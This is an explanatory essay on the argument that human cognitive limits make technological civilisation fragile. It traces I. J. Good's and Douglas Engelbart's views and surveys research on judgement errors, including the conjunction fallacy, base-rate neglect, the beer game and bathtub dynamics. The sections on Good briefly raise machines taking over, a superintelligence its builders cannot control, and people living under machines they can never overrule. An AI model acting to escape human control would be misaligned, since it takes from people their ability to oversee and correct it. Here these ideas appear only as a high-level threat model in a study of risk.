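# Human cognitive limits, the fragility of technological civilisation, and what they imply for machine intelligence

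## The argument, its origins and its terms

The argument from human cognitive limits holds that people cannot perceive, remember, work out or foresee enough to run a complex technological civilisation safely. It took something like its present form in the early 1960s, and people who accept it have drawn opposite conclusions from it. Some want machine intelligence, meaning artificial systems that perform intellectual work, to be built soon, while others think people with such limits should not hurry to build it. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on German codes during the Second World War, opens with the first conclusion: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." In 1998 Good suspected that "survival" should be replaced with "extinction".

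### Good's sentence and its revision

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine, now usually called a superintelligence, as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. That condition, which quotations of the passage often omit, implies that the builders would not know how to control the machine and would have to learn this from the machine.

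Most of Good's paper concerns neural networks, memory and meaning, and little of it defends his first sentence. C. F. Carter, writing on economic growth, had estimated that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world. Good valued the machine at a "megakeynes", a million times as much, because it would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely. He doubted that anyone would spend more than a millikeynes to build it. On those figures, the spending breaks even if the chance of success is one in a billion. But Good also wrote that the machine's value might be negative, since the human race might become redundant, so the calculation doesn't show whether to build it.

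The fullest account of why Good thought the machine had to come early is second-hand. James Barrat's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book *Our Final Invention*, says Good saw humanity beset by the arms race, pollution, war and other problems too complex to solve without better thinking. Good himself said, more loosely, that the machines might solve the problems "created by microbes and men", along with the new ones the machines would create.

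Barrat, a documentary film-maker, also published the revision. When the IEEE Computer Society gave Good its Computer Pioneer Award in 1998, he submitted a biographical note in the third person, which nobody read aloud at the ceremony. After Good's death his former assistant, Leslie Pendleton, gave Barrat a copy. In the note Good said he had written the 1965 sentence during the Cold War, and he proposed the change of word. His one reason was that international competition meant people could not prevent the machines from taking over. He also wrote that he thought people were lemmings. The IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good*, a biography that covers his code-breaking and his later consultancy for IBM, does not include the remark, so the evidence for the reversal is a few lines that Barrat made public.

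As early as 1959, Good's *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* named both Utopia and the extermination of the human race as possible results once machines design machines. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) wanted the world to end up with a single machine "oracle" under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. If America and Russia each built one first, he supposed that the two machines would hold a summit conference and decide to join together. By 1998 his view of rivalry between states had changed, and the later note includes no such merger.

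### Engelbart's version

In October 1962, Good gave the first of the talks on which he based his 1965 paper. That same month Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute in California, completed a report for the United States Air Force that began from a similar worry but took a different direction. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), Engelbart wrote that population and output were growing considerably, but that the complexity of human problems was growing faster, and that solutions were becoming more urgent as activity became faster and more global. In a reminiscence on the Doug Engelbart Institute's website, he recalled that he had noticed the growth of complexity speeding up and had imagined multiplying a measure of complexity by a measure of urgency.

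Engelbart compared complexity only with population and output. His worry becomes an argument about human limits only if the means of handling problems also lag behind complexity. He came closest to saying so in a programme he had drafted that May. In *Letter to Vannevar Bush and Program On Human Effectiveness*, Engelbart (1962) wrote that people's effectiveness against ever more complex and urgent problems was critical to the stability and progress of society. He also wrote that memory and visualisation are too weak for anyone to solve most real problems in the head. People therefore set problems down in words, numbers and drawings that they can rearrange.

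Engelbart concluded from this, as Good did not, that how well a person handles problems today is unlikely to be "intelligence limited". People always work on complex problems through language, physical tools, methods and training, all of which can be redesigned. To show how much tools matter, he and his colleagues made one worse by tying a pencil to a brick, then wrote with it. Their writing was slower and less precise, it had to be larger if the writer hurried, and writing a passage twice tired the arm. He suggested that if every pencil had been like that, record-keeping, commerce, government and even the habit of careful written argument would have developed differently, even with the same human brains.

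Tools could also improve human thinking. Engelbart (1963), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, imagined a typewriter with a pen-like reader that could copy passages from old drafts. Since rearranging text would take almost no effort, a writer could put ideas down in any order, sort them out later, and so follow more complicated trains of thought than before. A change in one basic skill would reorganise the more complex skills that depend on it. Engelbart wanted his researchers to build such tools for themselves first and use them to build the next ones. This loop resembles Good's, in which each machine designs its successor, except that people remain part of it and it doesn't require computers to become more intelligent.

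### The premises

Neither man set the reasoning out step by step. It comes to this:

1. Individual minds have limits. There are bounds on what any person can perceive, remember, infer or foresee, and people also make systematic errors of judgement.
2. Culture and institutions do not make up the shortfall. Writing, science, law, markets and the division of labour let people do together what none could do alone, but they fall short of what a technological civilisation now demands.
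3. Complex systems magnify the errors that get through. In power grids, financial markets or weapons systems, a small mistake can do great damage.
4. Civilisation as a whole is therefore at risk.

Almost nobody disputes the first premise, but it shows very little on its own, because no single mind runs a civilisation. People draw on cumulative culture, the knowledge and technique that generations have built up beyond what one person could invent, and they check each other. Whether the checking works depends on the kind of error. If a hundred people guess the weight of an ox and their errors scatter above and below the true weight, the average guess will probably be close. If they have all first looked at a scale that reads fifty kilos too heavy, the average will be about fifty kilos too heavy, however many people guess. An error in the same direction across people or occasions is a bias,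 and the second premise requires either biases or problems that nobody can solve.

If the trouble lies in the limits of human minds, a machine without those limits might help overcome them, which is a reason to build one. But the people who must design, test and govern that machine have the same limits. These points are compatible, and Good makes both in his 1965 paper. He calls for the machine to be built early in his first sentence, and by adding the condition that it be docile, he acknowledges that its makers may not know how to control it.

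### The terms

A system is fragile if a small fault or shock tends to cause it disproportionately large damage. A car factory that keeps no spare parts stops when the supplier of one cheap valve misses a delivery, but with a fortnight's stock it would barely be affected. A common source of fragility is tight coupling, a design in which one part's failure reaches the next before anyone can intervene. When a power line fails, its load moves at once to neighbouring lines. If they were already near capacity, they may fail before an operator has understood the first alarm.

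Collapse means a rapid and lasting loss of a society's organisation, from which recovery is possible. The western Roman Empire lost its administration and army in the fifth century, but people in the same lands later built states and cities again. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. An asteroid that killed everyone would be one example. Another might be a world in which people survived under machines they could never again overrule, which Good's word "redundant" could describe.

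The hazard rate is the probability per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. With a constant yearly rate *h*, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for *T* years is (1 − *h*)^*T*. A hypothetical rate of 0.1 per cent a year, too small for anyone to notice from one year to the next, gives a 9.5 per cent chance of catastrophe in a century and 63 per cent in a thousand years.

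A risk that accumulates in this way, for as long as a vulnerable condition lasts, is a state risk. Living with nuclear weapons on alert is a standard example, since every further year adds some danger. A transition risk is one that people run once, when they pass from one condition to another, such as by introducing superintelligence. A ship anchored off an exposed coast runs a state risk from storms while it lies there, and a transition risk when it crosses the sandbar into harbour. At the invented rate of 0.1 per cent a year, a crossing with a 5 per cent chance of disaster is as dangerous as about fifty-one years at anchor. Whether to cross now also depends on how safe the harbour is and whether the crew can use the wait to chart the sandbar. Researchers use timing models of superintelligence to work out roughly the same question.

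### Breaking down and ending

The fourth premise can mean either that civilisation often breaks down locally, as when a bank fails, a region loses power or a state falls apart, or that civilisation could end. Examples of local breakdown are easy to find, but inferring from them that civilisation could end requires further assumptions. Suppose the world consisted of ten regions, each with an independent one-in-a-hundred chance of breaking down in a given year. The chance that all ten would break down in the same year would be one in a hundred million million million. A global breakdown is a serious prospect only if the regional failures share a cause or spread from one region to another, as they do in tightly coupled systems. Even a global breakdown would end civilisation only if something also prevented recovery.

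Engelbart and Good were on different sides of this distinction. Engelbart wrote about the stability and continued progress of society, so a long run of local failures would be enough to justify his programme. Good wrote about survival, and his use of the word "early" is justified only if there is a real chance that humanity will not survive and that chance grows with delay.

### What each conclusion needs

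The case for building machine intelligence soon also assumes that machines would supply the ability people lack. If people mostly know what to do but fail to do it, a cleverer adviser would change little. Good saw this difficulty in 1962 and joked that the machines' political and economic suggestions would have to be sensible, but that the machines would also need impressive boxes to give them status. The case further assumes that the machines can be controlled, that the state risk they would remove is larger than any safety the builders could gain by taking longer, and that Engelbart's remedy, like any other that leaves people in charge, would be too weak or too slow. Engelbart's proposal in turn assumes that better tools, methods and training can still greatly increase human effectiveness, and that people would use the gain to contain dangers at least as fast as they used it to create new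 ones.

Anyone arguing for caution has to show that human fallibility matters more in this project than in ordinary engineering, for instance because AI developers would get no second attempt after a serious mistake. They must also hold that later builders would understand more than present ones, that the hazard rate in the meantime is low enough to justify waiting, and that waiting is possible. Good's pessimistic 1998 note doesn't help with the last point, because he believed that international competition had already taken the choice away. Someone who shares his fear and still recommends delay has to explain how rival states and companies could be brought to accept it.

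## How individual reasoning goes wrong

Herbert Simon, an American social scientist and a founder of artificial intelligence research, coined the usual term for the limits of individual minds, bounded rationality. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he argued that nobody has the information, time or computing power to make decisions the way economists then commonly described, by knowing every option, working out what each would lead to and picking the best. Even in chess, where the rules are few and the whole board is visible, no player can follow every line of play to the end. Players consider a few promising moves and choose one that seems good enough, which Simon later called satisficing.

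Attention and short-term memory are limited, and most adults can hold only a handful of unrelated items in mind at once. So people use shortcuts, which psychologists call heuristics. A shortcut isn't an error in itself. A cook who judges by colour whether meat is done will usually be right, but can be misled if the lighting changes. Simon compared rational behaviour to a pair of scissors, with the mind's capacities as one blade and the structure of the task as the other. The experiments below mostly use tasks that don't suit the shortcuts people bring to them.

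### Judging how likely things are

Two events can't be more likely to happen together than either one is to happen. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, found that people often judge otherwise, an error they named the conjunction fallacy. They described a woman called Linda, who was thirty-one, outspoken and a philosophy graduate, and who had cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement, and 85 per cent chose the second. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people judge how well a description fits a category and report this as a probability, and Linda's description fits "feminist bank teller" better than "bank teller".

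People who estimate risks for a living made the same error. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and the geometric mean of their answers was 0.14 per cent. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations, and their mean was 0.47 per cent. An invasion and a suspension together cannot be more likely than a suspension alone, but the invasion supplied a cause for the suspension, and the mean estimate was more than three times as high.

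Doctors made the error too. In one of five problems, Tversky and Kahneman gave internists a patient with a blood clot in the lung and asked them to rank possible symptoms by probability. Partial paralysis is very unusual in such a patient and shortness of breath is typical. Across the five problems, an average of 91 per cent of the doctors ranked the combination of an unusual symptom and a typical one as more probable than the unusual symptom alone.

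Tversky and Kahneman warned that people who judge a plan by imagining scenarios tend to overrate its chance of success relative to its chance of failure. A plan whose every step will probably work makes a convincing story, but it can fail in many ways, each of them unlikely. If a plan has ten independent steps and each has a 95 per cent chance of working, the whole plan has only about a 60 per cent chance. Anyone who plans for safety by imagining scenarios can make this mistake.

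Another error, base-rate neglect, is ignoring how common something was to begin with. In *Interpretation by Physicians of Clinical Laboratory Results*, Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys (1978) asked sixty doctors and students at Harvard's teaching hospitals about a disease that affects one person in a thousand and a test that gives a false positive in 5 per cent of healthy people. The respondents had to estimate the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease, if nothing else is known about them. Among a thousand people, about fifty healthy ones will test positive along with the one who is ill, so the answer is about 2 per cent. Eleven of the sixty answered correctly, while twenty-seven gave the most common answer, 95 per cent.

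Doctors have given similar answers about tests in everyday use. *Explaining computation of predictive values* cites a survey in which 95 of 100 physicians put the chance that a woman with a positive screening mammogram has cancer at 70 to 80 per cent. The correct figure was 7.8 per cent. The same arithmetic applies to an operator watching for a rare failure in a power station. Most alarms will be false even if the detector is good, and an operator who doesn't expect this may panic at the first alarm or stop trusting the detector after several false ones.

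### Large numbers and fast growth

In a study from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups of people how much their households would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. They told one group that the measure would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Psychologists call this indifference to quantity "scope insensitivity".

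This experiment is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. The researchers also told people what share of the bird population was at stake, which was much less than 1 per cent, less than 1 per cent, or about 2 per cent. A respondent who cared about the population's survival rather than each bird had little reason to give very different answers. In other surveys people have offered more to prevent more harm, although usually much less than in proportion, which suggests that they respond weakly to scale but seldom ignore it completely.

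Exponential growth is even harder to judge by eye. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) showed people a pollution index with values of 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years, and asked them to predict its value five years later. Each value is about 2.7 times the one before, so the correct answer is roughly 22,000. In such tests, it was not unusual for two-thirds of participants to give less than a tenth of the correct value. Neither an explanation of exponential growth nor everyday experience with growing quantities improved the answers.

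In an epidemic, underestimating exponential growth leaves people unprepared. If 100 people are infected and the number doubles every three days, there will be 102,400 cases after thirty days, but someone who expects another 100 cases every three days will prepare for 1,100. *Correcting Misperceptions of Exponential Coronavirus Growth Increases Support for Social Distancing* reports three experiments that Lammers, Crusius and Gast ran with Americans in March 2020. Participants tended to see the spread of the virus as linear. Unlike in the 1975 tests, short instructions reduced the error, and people who received them became more willing to support distancing.

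### Controlling a system that reacts

In these experiments, people answer a question and their answer has no further effect. People who run a power grid or a national economy act, wait, see what changes and act again, and part of what they see results from their own earlier actions.

Dietrich Dörner, a German psychologist, used computer simulations to study how individual reasoning goes wrong. In the best known, 48 participants each spent ten simulated years as mayor of Lohhausen, a town of some 3,700 people that lived mainly from a municipal watch factory. The mayors had far more power than real ones, and about two thousand linked variables responded to their decisions. Some mayors left the town prosperous and others ruined it. In *The Logic of Failure*, Dörner wrote that the successful ones asked more often why things happened and checked whether their measures had worked. The others tended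 to jump from one problem to the next, or to bury themselves in a small one they could solve.

In another of his simulations, twelve people took charge of Tanaland, an invented region of East Africa. A typical participant improved medical care and the food supply, and both measures succeeded at first. The population then grew exponentially while food production grew only linearly, and famine followed. The participant had caused it by solving the earlier problems one at a time.

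Intelligence helps with problems like governing Lohhausen, but it leaves most of the difference in people's performance unexplained. Scores on ordinary intelligence tests didn't predict who would govern Lohhausen itself well, but that result hasn't generally held up. *Complex Problem Solving and Intelligence* (Stadler et al., 2015) combined later studies and found an average correlation of about 0.43 between intelligence and performance.

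Dörner's simulations have so many parts that it is hard to tell which mistake caused a failure. The beer distribution game, which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed for teaching, is much simpler. Four players run a supply chain as retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Each week they ship beer to the player below them and order more from the player above, and an order takes at least three or four weeks to arrive. A case in stock costs fifty cents a week and an unfilled order costs a dollar. Players may not consult each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. The only outside change is in customer demand, which rises from four cases a week to eight in the fifth week and stays there.

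In *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, Sterman (1987) analysed eleven games simulating a beer supply chain, with 44 players who included MIT students and business executives. He chose these from 48 games because their handwritten records were accurate enough. The teams' costs were on average ten times higher than those of a simple ordering rule, tuned to keep costs low, that used only the information available to the players. Stocks ran out one after another up the chain, and worried players ordered more and more. Factory orders peaked at an average of 32 cases a week, four times what customers were buying. When the beer arrived, the shortages turned into gluts and orders collapsed.

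Sterman could describe most players' behaviour with one equation:

orders = expected demand + *α* × (*S′* − *S* − *β* × *SL*)

Here *S* is the player's stock, which is negative if there are unfilled orders, and *SL* is the supply line, the beer ordered but not yet received. *S′* is a target for the two, *α* is the share of the gap the player tries to close each week, and *β* is the share of the supply line the player takes into account. For this rule, costs are lowest when *β* is 1. The players' average *β* was 0.34, and only five of the 44 took account of more than two-thirds of their supply line.

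Suppose a retailer is ten cases short and deliveries take four weeks. If the retailer forgets outstanding orders, they will order ten extra cases this week and ten more in each of the next three weeks, because the shelf still looks as empty as before. Forty extra cases will then arrive to fill a gap of ten. Sterman compared this to a diner who orders another meal every time the waiter passes because no food has come yet.

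Most players wrongly blamed outside events for the swings. Demand had changed only once, but the mistake was natural because nobody could see the whole chain. It also kept them from learning, because a manager who blames fickle customers will try to forecast demand better and keep ordering in the same way.

Each player had only a dollar at stake, and real managers, unlike the players, can telephone their suppliers. But later experiments suggest that surprise and secrecy don't fully explain the problem. In *Order Stability in Supply Chains* (2014), Croson, Donohue, Katok and Sterman kept demand constant, without even the single jump, and told every player so, but orders still swung widely.

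### A bathtub with numbers

The beer game combines delays, several people and incomplete information. Sweeney and Sterman (2000), in *Bathtub dynamics*, removed all of these. They gave MIT business students a graph of water flowing into and out of a bathtub and asked them to graph the amount of water in the tub over time. The water in the tub is called a stock, and the tap and the drain are called flows. The stock rises whenever more flows in than out, whether the inflow is rising or falling.

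Suppose a tub holds 100 litres and the drain removes 50 litres a minute. Someone opens the tap wide and then steadily closes it.

| Minute | Water in (litres) | Water out (litres) | Water in the tub at the end (litres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 50 | 140 |
| 2 | 80 | 50 | 170 |
| 3 | 70 | 50 | 190 |
| 4 | 60 | 50 | 200 |
| 5 | 50 | 50 | 200 |
| 6 | 40 | 50 | 190 |
| 7 | 30 | 50 | 170 |
| 8 | 20 | 50 | 140 |
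| 9 | 10 | 50 | 100 |

Suppose water runs into a bathtub while some drains out, and the inflow falls from the first minute to the last. The tub keeps filling until the inflow drops to 50 litres a minute, the rate at which water is draining. After nine minutes, with the tap almost shut, the tub holds as much water as it did at the start. Many people would draw the water level falling the whole time, as the inflow does. In *Why Don't Well-Educated Adults Understand Accumulation?*, Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2009) called this the correlation heuristic, the assumption that a stock behaves like the flows that feed it.

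The students in the bathtub study earned about three-quarters of the marks when the inflow jumped between two fixed levels, but only about half when it rose and fell gradually. Most had studied mathematics, science or economics, and the calculation needs only addition and subtraction. Other researchers have since given such tasks to students of engineering, medicine, biology and the humanities and found broadly the same result.

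The same confusion affects views on climate policy. Sterman and Sweeney (2007) found that most of the MIT graduate students they tested thought the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air could level off while people emitted it faster than oceans and plants removed it. Someone who believes this will think it safe to wait, because they expect the problem to ease soon after people act.

### From the laboratory to global risks

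Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of advanced AI, was among the first to apply this research to the largest risks. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (2006), a draft of a chapter published two years later, he starts from the premise that hardly anyone wants to destroy the world, since even reckless scientists and greedy companies need it to pursue their aims. If people do cause a catastrophe, they will probably do it by mistake, which makes the psychology of mistakes important.

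Much of the evidence concerns how experience distorts people's judgement of risk. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, cites a study in which people's errors about the frequency of various causes of death closely tracked how selectively two newspapers reported them. He also describes people on flood plains who turn down insurance even when the government subsidises it heavily. They seem to prepare for floods no worse than the worst they remember. Dams and levees can make this worse by preventing the small floods that would have kept people careful. Nobody remembers a human extinction, so anyone who judges its probability by memory will put it close to zero, whatever the true figure is.

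Yudkowsky also claimed that very large death tolls, and extinction above all, push people into a "different mode of thinking". People who would never hurt a child, he wrote, hear about a threat to the whole species and wonder aloud whether it deserves to survive. This was an observation that he did not test. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) ran experiments for *The Psychology of Existential Risk* and found that participants mostly thought extinction would be bad and that humanity should prevent it. But most of them saw a bigger difference between no catastrophe and the death of 80 per cent of humanity than between the death of 80 per cent and the death of everyone. That looks more like a failure to count the future generations who could descend from the surviving 20 per cent than like the detachment Yudkowsky described. Some people may also reject, after reflection, the view that those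 generations count.

Near the end of his chapter, Yudkowsky warns readers that learning about biases can make their own reasoning worse. He cites a study by Taber and Lodge in which politically knowledgeable people were better able to argue against views they disliked, and so became more biased in what they accepted. A list of biases can have the same effect, because nearly any argument a reader dislikes will resemble some error on it. He advises readers to show first that an opponent has the facts wrong, and only then to ask what psychological error caused the mistake. In *Know yourself*, an essay based on the chapter, Harack likewise urges readers to criticise themselves most of all.

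The advice matters because these biases can lead people to underestimate a risk or to overestimate it. Someone who dismisses the danger of an engineered pandemic may be judging by memory, as the people on the flood plain do, while someone who fears it after reading a vivid, detailed scenario may be committing the conjunction fallacy. Psychological research can show that both judgements are unreliable, but the size of the risk depends on biology and on what people do with it.

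### Are the errors real?

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued since the late 1980s that many of these errors come more from how the questions are posed than from bad reasoning. In everyday speech "probable" can mean plausible, and a listener assumes that a speaker mentions Linda's student politics for a reason. He also holds that minds are suited to counting cases and not to handling percentages, which are a recent invention.

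Tversky and Kahneman themselves provided the best early evidence for the second point. They asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had also had one. Sixty-five per cent gave the second group the higher figure, which is impossible because everyone in that group also belongs to the first. When they asked other students how many out of 100 men belonged to each group, only 25 per cent made the error. The error rate fell to 11 per cent when students also had to estimate how many of the men were over 55.

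Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage found a similar effect for medical tests in 1995. *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency* illustrates their method with a mammogram that detects 90 per cent of cancers and gives a false alarm in 9 per cent of healthy women, in a population where 1 per cent have cancer. In what Gigerenzer calls natural frequencies, ten of every thousand women have cancer and nine of them test positive, as do about 89 of the 990 healthy women. A positive result therefore means cancer in 9 cases out of 98, or about 9 per cent. With natural frequencies the problem needs only one division, and in the 1995 experiments the share of correct solutions rose from 16 to 46 per cent when they were used.

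*Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* reports that doctors get Bayesian inference problems right about 10 per cent of the time when the figures are given as conditional probabilities, as they usually are in medical texts. Natural frequencies help a lot, but 76 per cent of the participants in a meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs still failed when given them, according to *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*.

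Gigerenzer's point about language explains less. In one test, Tversky and Kahneman avoided the word "probable" and asked students which sequence of dice rolls they wanted to bet on. Of those who could win real money, 65 per cent chose a sequence that was another option with one extra roll added in front, so it could win only if the shorter one did. Tversky and Kahneman also asked 62 of the doctors whether they had assumed that a symptom was the patient's only one, which would have excused their rankings, and 60 said they had not.

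Larger and more recent studies support the main results, with some exceptions. Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021) repeated an experiment that supporters and critics of the conjunction fallacy had designed together, this time with 1,032 people. They found the fallacy again for Linda but not for a second character, James, and saw no sign that ambiguous wording had caused it. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), by Klein and colleagues, tested thirteen psychological effects on more than 6,000 people in 36 groups. Several classic errors of judgement replicated well, including anchoring, in which an arbitrary number pulls a later estimate towards it. The two effects that failed to replicate involved subtle cues, such as the sight of a flag, changing people's opinions.

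Tversky and Kahneman conceded that they had built their problems to provoke errors and so could not say how common such errors are elsewhere. Gigerenzer is probably right that they are rarer in ordinary life than the textbook percentages suggest. But his criticism does little to undermine the experiments on dynamic systems, where people go wrong even though the quantities are already whole numbers of beer cases and litres of water. And the probability of a nuclear war this decade cannot be restated as a count, because there is no population of similar decades to draw on.

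### Training, money and feedback

Expertise protects people from such errors only some of the time. When Tversky and Kahneman hid the two statements about Linda in a list of eight, 85 per cent of doctoral students in decision science made the error, about the same rate as undergraduates who had never studied statistics. When the comparison was displayed openly, only 36 per cent of graduate students with several statistics courses made it, against 82 per cent of untrained undergraduates. Training didn't change what seemed likely to people at first sight. It helped them apply a rule once they saw that it was relevant, but outside a laboratory the relevant comparison is rarely so easy to see.

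Paying people has also had mixed results. In the dice experiment, as many students chose the inferior bet for real money as for imaginary money. But in *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, Charness, Karni and Levin (2009) found significantly fewer errors about Linda when they paid small rewards for correct answers. The error rate fell much further when participants could discuss the question, especially in groups of three, and they conclude that the fallacy may matter little in real economic decisions. That conclusion is too broad for judgements about catastrophe, because a group can spot a logical error once one member sees it, but perhaps none of its members knows how likely an invasion is.

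Practice improves people's control of dynamic systems more than Sterman's results alone would suggest. When Fu and Gonzalez had people play the beer game repeatedly, the players improved significantly. Some American teachers have reported that school pupils who learned to model stocks and flows did reasonably well on the bathtub tasks. Dörner found that experienced executives handled one of his simulations better than students did. Most of these failures, then, happen on the first attempt and are not fixed properties of the brain. Many people can learn to avoid them if they get to try again.

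In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Gary Klein, a psychologist who admires the intuition of firefighters and nurses, agreed that good expert judgement requires an environment regular enough to learn from and prompt, clear feedback. Weather forecasters have both, and they learn by the next morning whether it rained. When American forecasters announce a 70 per cent chance of rain, it rains on about 70 per cent of those days. Experts on politics wait years to learn whether they were right, and the answer is often ambiguous.

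People who manage the risk of rare catastrophes can learn little about that risk from their own experience. An engineer who has run a plant for forty years may want to know whether its chance of disaster is 0.1 per cent a year or 1 per cent. The chance of forty years without a disaster is 96 per cent at the lower rate and still 67 per cent at the higher one. If the engineer began by thinking the two rates equally likely, forty years without a disaster should raise confidence in the lower rate only from 50 to 59 per cent. In practice those years feel like proof, and every precaution skipped during them will seem to have been unnecessary. If nobody survives the disaster, nobody will learn that the estimate was wrong.

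## What inherited knowledge and institutions add to individual minds

People misjudge risks, yet they have built cities, power stations and hospitals. One possible explanation is that starting a civilisation takes less intelligence than running one safely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of this idea in *Science AMA series* (2014), a question-and-answer session on Reddit, where he described humans as "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". He thought they filled that niche because they got there first, not because they were especially well suited to it.

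### Only just clever enough?

In *How minimal is our intelligence?* (2012), posted on the internet forum LessWrong, Douglas Reay set out and disputed a similar argument by the pseudonymous American essayist Gwern. Gwern argued that if people could easily solve the problems that civilisation brings, they could probably have started a civilisation earlier, when they were less intelligent. They would then have faced the same problems with less ability. A species that starts a civilisation as soon as it can should therefore expect to find those problems hard.

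Gwern's inference holds only if everything else civilisation needs was already in place and people lacked only enough intelligence. By analogy, a slowly growing child who tries every day to reach a shelf will be barely tall enough on the day she first succeeds. But if nobody puts up the shelf until she is fifteen, she may reach it easily on her first try.

Reay argues that cities came late in human history because the farming and grain storage they depended on could not begin until the climate settled after the last glacial period, which ended about 12,000 years ago. A city needs food that farmers can grow every year and store against famine, which in practice meant several kinds of large-seeded grass, such as wheat and barley. The Fertile Crescent, in the Near East, had an unusual variety of these grasses and a long dry season that suited them. People there were storing grain in crude stone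 pits by about 9500 BCE, and by 6000 BCE they had buildings that kept 80 tons of wheat in good condition for at least four years. Cities such as Ur, in what is now southern Iraq, came later.

Archaeology supports him. Within several thousand years of that date, people took up farming independently in the Near East, China, Mexico, the Andes and New Guinea. Populations with no contact are unlikely to have all reached the same level of intelligence at about the same time, but they did share a change of climate. In *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?*, Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2001) argued that glacial climates were too dry, too variable and too low in carbon dioxide for farming to succeed.

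Climate can't be the whole explanation, though, because nobody founded a city during an earlier warm period, between about 130,000 and 110,000 years ago. Reay explains the difference by diet. The brain needs a fatty acid called DHA, which he says early humans got from fish in African lakes and rivers until about 80,000 years ago, when a new gene let them make it from other foods and move away from the water. This is the weakest part of his case, because skeletons roughly 100,000 years old from the caves of Skhul and Qafzeh, in Israel, show that people had reached the edge of the Fertile Crescent before the gene appeared.

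Reay's description fits a group of genes called FADS, which seem to have kept changing long after farming began. Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026), in *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, found that natural selection favoured the same version of one of these genes in Europe and East Asia. That version probably helped people live on the plant-heavy diet of farmers, and it became much more common in East Asia within the past hundred generations. *The selection landscape and genetic legacy of ancient Eurasians* puts the start of selection on these genes earlier than previous studies did, which allows a little more time for the change Reay describes.

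Reay also saw no evidence that people had become more intelligent between the two warm periods. Geneticists now have some evidence of change since the second one began, but it is hard to interpret. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, analysed DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years. They calculated polygenic scores, which add up many genetic variants, weighting each by how closely it tracks a trait in people alive today. The average score for performance on intelligence tests rose by 0.74 standard deviations over ten thousand years, mostly before about 2,000 years ago. They found no trend in the scores for brain volume.

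A rise in the score predicts a smaller rise in ability. If the score accounts for 5 per cent of the variation in test results, for example, a rise of 0.74 standard deviations predicts a gain of about two and a half IQ points. The full genetic change could be larger, because no score captures every relevant variant. The change could also have had little to do with intelligence. The score's weights come from data on people in industrial societies with schools and written tests, and many of the variants also lower traits linked to type 2 diabetes, so selection may have favoured them for another reason.

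Other geneticists are cautious too. According to Infobae's *La evolución humana se aceleró en los últimos 10.000 años* (2026), Iain Mathieson, one of Colbran's co-authors, finds the evidence on single variants solid but has reservations about complex traits. Arbel Harpak of the University of Texas warned that changes in ancestry can look like selection. Akbari and colleagues had tried to rule this out for a related trait, years of schooling. They used weights from East Asia, where populations have a separate history, and found the same trend.

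The timing of the change matters more to Gwern's argument than its exact size. *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans* also reports a rising score for general cognition, in 3,244 ancient West Eurasians. But *Evolutionary Trajectories of Complex Traits in European Populations of Modern Humans* reports that such scores stagnated or fell slightly in Europe before farming arrived. If the later rise is real, it looks more like a result of settled life than its cause. Nobody knows whether the same thing happened elsewhere, because Colbran and colleagues covered five regions of the world but didn't test cognitive traits.

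So Gwern's inference is valid only if intelligence was the last missing condition, which the spread of farming after the last ice age makes doubtful. It also requires that people have not moved far past the threshold since. Nutrition, health and schooling affect what people can do, as genes do, and average IQ scores rose by about three points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century. Psychologists dispute how much of that was a gain in general ability, but people today may be well above the level of the first city-dwellers. Finally, the inference requires that problems have grown along with civilisation, since founding a city and containing a pandemic require different things.

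### Knowledge that nobody worked out

Individual minds may be barely adequate, but most of what people know came from someone else. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann et al., 2007) found that two-year-old children did about as well as chimpanzees on problems involving space, quantity and cause, but were much better at learning from others. The paper suggests that people are set apart early in life mainly by their ability to copy.

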